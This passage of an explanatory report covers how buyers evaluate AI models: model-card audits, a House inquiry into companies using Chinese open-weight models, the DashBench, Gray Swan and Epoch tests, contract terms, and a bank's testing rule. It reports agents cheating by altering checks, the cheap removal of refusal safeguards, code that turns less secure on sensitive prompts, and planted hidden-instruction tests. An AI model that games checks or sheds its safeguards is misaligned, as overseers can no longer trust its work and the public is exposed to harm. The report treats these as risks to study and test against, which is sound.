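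Brundage and colleagues would reduce the problem by having auditors state each audit's scope, level of assurance and conditions for remaining valid. An accurate label could read "AAL-1 audit of hacking risks, March version, valid until the safeguards change." This label is less attractive in an advertisement than "independently verified", so developers will probably not use it unless a law or a large customer requires it.

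## How buyers choose and check models

No American government has licensed a verifier yet, so buyers have to choose models on the evidence they can find or produce themselves. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a report on three companies that had chosen Chinese open-weight models: Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool.

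### What the three companies wanted

The chairmen concluded that American companies adopt Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American ones. The companies have mostly said the same in public. The details below come from IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Fortune (2026) and Jones's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (2026).

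| | Airbnb | DoorDash | Anysphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | Customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen | 25 model families from several developers | A Moonshot model, as the base for its own Composer 2 |
| Main known uses | An assistant for guests and hosts; summaries of about 250,000 support cases and calls a day | Code review, among others | A coding model sold under Anysphere's name |
| Attraction | "Fast and cheap" | "Better quality" at a "cheaper cost" | Results close to the top American models at a fraction of the cost |

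SuperCLUE, a Chinese group that ranks models, estimated that Chinese models typically cost about a fifth as much as foreign ones (cited in The Wire China, 2025).

Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading site for open models over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Downloads are a rough guide to use, since a company can download a model once and run it for years, or never run it.

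### The safety documents they had

None of the quoted reasons involves a safety document. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. They could read whatever the developers had published with the models, but no supplier was obliged to answer their questions.

Those publications may have told them little. Many model cards for open-weight models contain only a general safety warning, and the AI Safety Index's reviewers found almost no evidence that Alibaba looks for dangerous abilities in its models. A company that downloads such a model has to do most of the safety testing itself.

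According to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test* (2026), the committees asked the three companies for evidence of that testing, including lists of models, comparisons with alternatives, risk assessments and security tests, and for an explanation of any tests they had skipped. The companies provided documents and briefings, but the public has seen little of what they tested. Airbnb's technology chief, Ahmad Al-Dahle, told Mills (2026), in *How I use AI*, that the company limits the data its agents can reach and attacks them to find weaknesses.

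Anysphere, which makes Cursor, did not at first disclose that it had built Composer 2 on a Moonshot model. The public found out only when an independent developer identified the model. Until then, Cursor's customers could not have known which company's model card to look for.

### How far to trust the security argument

The chairmen are promoting two policies, an American programme to build open-weight models and a ban on Chinese ones in federal contract work. The press release for the findings, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), has a headline about China trying to get American companies "addicted". The critics have interests too. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), which quotes experts calling the inquiry politically driven, was published by Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, and Airbnb and DoorDash save money by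 using Chinese models. It makes more sense to weigh the chairmen's claims one at a time than to accept or reject them all together.

The claim about customers' data is fairly weak for these companies. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, told Lung that Chinese companies "don't have access to any data" (*Airbnb's Chesky says US 'misunderstanding' use of Chinese open-source AI models*). Airbnb runs the models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China. Other software connected to the model could still leak data. A company that sends its data to a model hosted in China has much more reason to worry.

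Hidden faults are harder to rule out. The chairmen cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. A buyer who tests only ordinary prompts would miss this fault, though the finding doesn't show that anyone planted it. The chairmen have also accused Chinese developers of copying American models' abilities by collecting those models' answers, but they acknowledged in their July letter to DoorDash that such copying does not by itself show that a model contains malicious code.

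The chairmen also warn that safeguards on open-weight models are easy to remove. For an estimated $4,400, an attacker could cut the share of harmful requests that Z.ai's newest model refuses from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. This is a serious danger to the public, but Airbnb using Qwen to summarize phone calls would not add to it, because attackers can download open-weight models either way.

Finally, the chairmen compare Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress set aside $5 billion to replace. DoorDash said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, although one might take six months. DoorDash can also keep using a model it has downloaded even if the developer changes the terms for later versions. Customers of Claude Fable 5, an American model, had no such protection when they lost access in June. The Huawei comparison works better for products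 like Composer 2, whose buyers may not know what they would have to replace.

The report gives buyers good reasons to find out where a model came from and to test it. Its public findings don't show that Airbnb's or DoorDash's systems were unsafe, though the committees also have a classified annex that outsiders can't assess. Bot Mutiny read roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages and found no allegation in them that any of the three companies had broken the law.

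### What DoorDash tested for itself

DoorDash has published its own unusually detailed test, DashBench. The company had different combinations of models look for problems in 105 past changes to its software. In most combinations, one model flags suspicious code, and another investigates and drops the false alarms.

| Scout and reviewer | Real problems found | Reports that were real | Critical problems found | Cost per change |
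|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 (DoorDash's production system) | 53.6% | 87.0% | 62.5% | $3.91 |
| Kimi K2.6 and Claude Fable 5 | 65.2% | 89.2% | 80.0% | $3.81 |
| Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.8% | 82.3% | 72.5% | $2.35 |
| GPT 5.5 alone | 30.7% | 84.1% | 37.5% | $0.75 |

The first two columns of percentages give a critical problem eight times the weight of a minor one.

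DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang praised the quality and price of Moonshot's Kimi, and the second row supports this. But that combination also replaced the American reviewer with a newer one. In the third row, where only the scout changed, the cost fell by 40% and the system found fewer problems overall, but more of the critical ones (29 out of 40 instead of 25). So Kimi probably accounts for much of the saving, and Claude Fable 5 for much of the better quality. A buyer who changed both models at once and tested only the result could easily credit the wrong model.

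DoorDash found that its engineers were often wrong about which problems were real. It compared their judgments with the original findings and an AI judge's verdicts, and staff re-examined the cases where the three differed. A bank that tests replies to complaints will need a similar check, because its staff won't always agree on what a good reply is.

DashBench measures how well a model does its job, which is only part of what the committees asked about. Just eight of the 105 changes involved security or privacy. A model could do well on DashBench and still have a hidden fault that none of these cases triggers.

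Some unwanted behaviour is easy to find. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* describes how Qwen avoids the subject of Tiananmen Square. A news organization could discover this in an afternoon. A bank that wants a model to handle complaints about overdraft fees might reasonably decide that this behaviour doesn't matter.

### Downloaded and hosted models

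A bank that downloads an open-weight model can keep the exact version it tested. It can record a cryptographic hash of the files, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and check the hash before each installation. It can also study the model's internal workings or hire someone to do so. However, the model's faults remain until the bank itself notices them and installs a replacement.

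With a hosted model, the developer can repair a fault for every customer at once, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. But the developer can also change the model, or the filters around it, after the bank has finished testing. The bank should therefore keep a fixed set of old complaints and regularly rerun them through the model, even if its name stays the same.

The set has to be fairly large. Suppose the model makes serious errors in 2% of replies and an update doubles this to 4%. With 500 complaints, the bank would expect the number of serious errors to rise from 10 to 20, which could just about be chance. With 1,000, it would expect a rise from 20 to 40, which would be hard to explain by chance.

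### Tests of agents and of real work

Most buyers can't build a test like DashBench, but they can consult outside tests. The AI security company Gray Swan writes its own tests, runs them on new models and publishes the results. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a 25-scenario test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent asked to repair a program might, for example, alter the checks so that the broken program passes.

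| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |

Google DeepMind made both Gemini models, and Gray Swan dates its reports on them six days apart, but one cheated more than twice as often as the other. A grade for the company's safety practices would therefore be a poor guide to either model. All four models are closed, but *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on 2 December that open-weight models did worst. In Gray Swan's November competition to break models' safeguards, the easiest model to break came from the American company Nvidia, so the weakness isn't limited to Chinese models.

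Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also stops outsiders from checking them. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models did best of the four. Gray Swan has an independence policy, and nothing suggests that his board seat affected the scores, but a buyer should look for a second test with similar results.

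Buyers have reason to be cautious about the benchmark tables in model cards. A benchmark that checks only the final answer can reward an agent for cheating, so a high score may partly reflect behaviour the buyer wants to avoid. For example, a bank that wants an agent to close complaints should check whether the agent resolved them or just marked them as resolved.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% on average and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. OpenAI claimed at launch that Astra beat Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches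 GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

The 17-point gap does not prove that Fable is better for everyone. Epoch's October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In a test that small, a single task that one model completes and the other fails entirely would create a nine-point gap. The two models' predecessors tied at 65% in that round (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), so a buyer who relied on the October result would have missed the difference between the November versions.

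Another November test put the two models in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including finance and law, but found it weak at software engineering. The overall score on Epoch's own index obscures similar differences. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) shows that the earlier Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by two points overall but trailed it by three on software engineering.

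A model card's benchmark table can help a bank choose three or four models to try, but the bank shouldn't choose between those models based on small differences in their scores. Some of the benchmarks may also be faulty. When Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks, it verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

### What to ask for in a contract

A contract can give a buyer some of the information that model cards leave out and the right to claim compensation if the supplier breaks a promise.

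| Term | What a bank could ask for | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Version changes | 30 days' notice, and use of the old version for 90 days | The supplier may need to fix a dangerous fault at once |
| Incidents | Notice within 72 hours if the model, or a close relative, gets past its controls | The supplier may not yet know what happened |
| Outside reports | Full reports in confidence, or a list of what the supplier removed | The supplier may have promised secrecy to others |
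| Test access | Permission to attack the bank's own installation | The supplier's usage rules may forbid hacking tests |
| Origin | The name, version and developer of every model in the product | A vendor may call this a trade secret |
| Liability | Compensation if specified claims in the model card are false | The supplier will want a low limit |

The last term matters because software contracts often limit a supplier's liability to about a year's fees. If a bank pays $300,000 a year and a faulty model costs it $3 million in refunds, the bank can recover at most about a tenth of its loss.

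Most buyers can't insist on terms like these. A customer that pays $1 million a year to a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue provides 0.005% of that revenue. Governments, the largest banks and the cloud companies that resell models have much more influence. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to ask suppliers of language models for a model, system or data card, among other documents. A supplier that prepares a document for the government can give it to other customers at little extra cost.

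The law can also strengthen a buyer's position. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires certain terms in financial firms' contracts for technology that supports critical or important functions. They include rights to inspect and audit the supplier, notice of developments that could seriously affect the service, and an exit plan. If the Act covers its complaints system, a bank in Frankfurt can tell a developer that the bank can't legally sign without these terms, while a bank in San Francisco has to negotiate for them.

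Smaller buyers can negotiate through a trade association, or buy from a vendor that accepts responsibility for the model inside its product. Being able to change suppliers also helps a buyer negotiate. DoorDash, for example, can tell a supplier that it has tested ten combinations of models and could switch.

A company that downloads a free model can usually negotiate only with the firm that hosts it. The host can promise to keep data in one country and not to swap the model, but it is unlikely to guarantee the behavior of a model it didn't build. The House chairmen's proposed "AI bill of materials", a list of the models in a product and their origins, would help these buyers and Cursor's customers.

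### A bank sorts the claims in a model card

Suppose a bank sends 200,000 replies to complaints a year and wants a hosted model to draft them. It can't check everything in the card, so it needs a rule for what to test. A test is worth paying for when:

chance that the claim is false × loss the test would prevent > cost of the test

The bank can accept serious errors in 0.5% of replies, and the card's results on professional tasks suggest that the model is good enough. But the bank thinks there is a 20% chance that the real error rate is 2%. That would produce 3,000 extra bad replies a year and cost $300,000 at $100 each, so the expected loss is $60,000. Having staff check 1,000 trial replies costs $15,000 and would almost certainly show whether the rate is 0.5% or 2%, so the bank should run the test.

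| Claim in the card | Decision | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| The model does well on professional tasks | Test | Checks 1,000 trial replies, and repeats the test after each update |
| It resists hidden instructions | Test, and limit the damage | Plants instructions in 300 dummy letters; gives the model only the file of the customer who wrote |
| It rarely works around its controls | Limit the damage | Gives the model no internet access and no power to send replies |
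| The developer had the right to use its training data | Insure | Asks the supplier to cover any copyright claims |
| It can't help to develop a new biological weapon | Accept | Leaves this to outside evaluators and governments |

If none of the 300 dummy letters fools the model, the bank can be about 95% confident that attacks of that kind succeed less than 1% of the time. A cleverer attack might still work, so the bank also limits what the model can access. The bank may accept the claim about biological weapons without having good evidence for it. The claim matters a great deal to the public, but the complaints system would work equally well if the claim were false.

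Some risk will remain. For instance, the model might give thousands of customers the same wrong advice before anyone notices. If the bank puts the chance of a $10 million loss at 0.5% a year, the expected cost is $50,000 a year. A small bank might sensibly pay $80,000 a year to insure against a loss that could ruin it, while a large one could bear the loss itself. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, so the bank should check that its policy covers AI before relying on it. Insurance would pay for the bank's losses, but having staff read replies before they go out could keep customers from getting the wrong advice.
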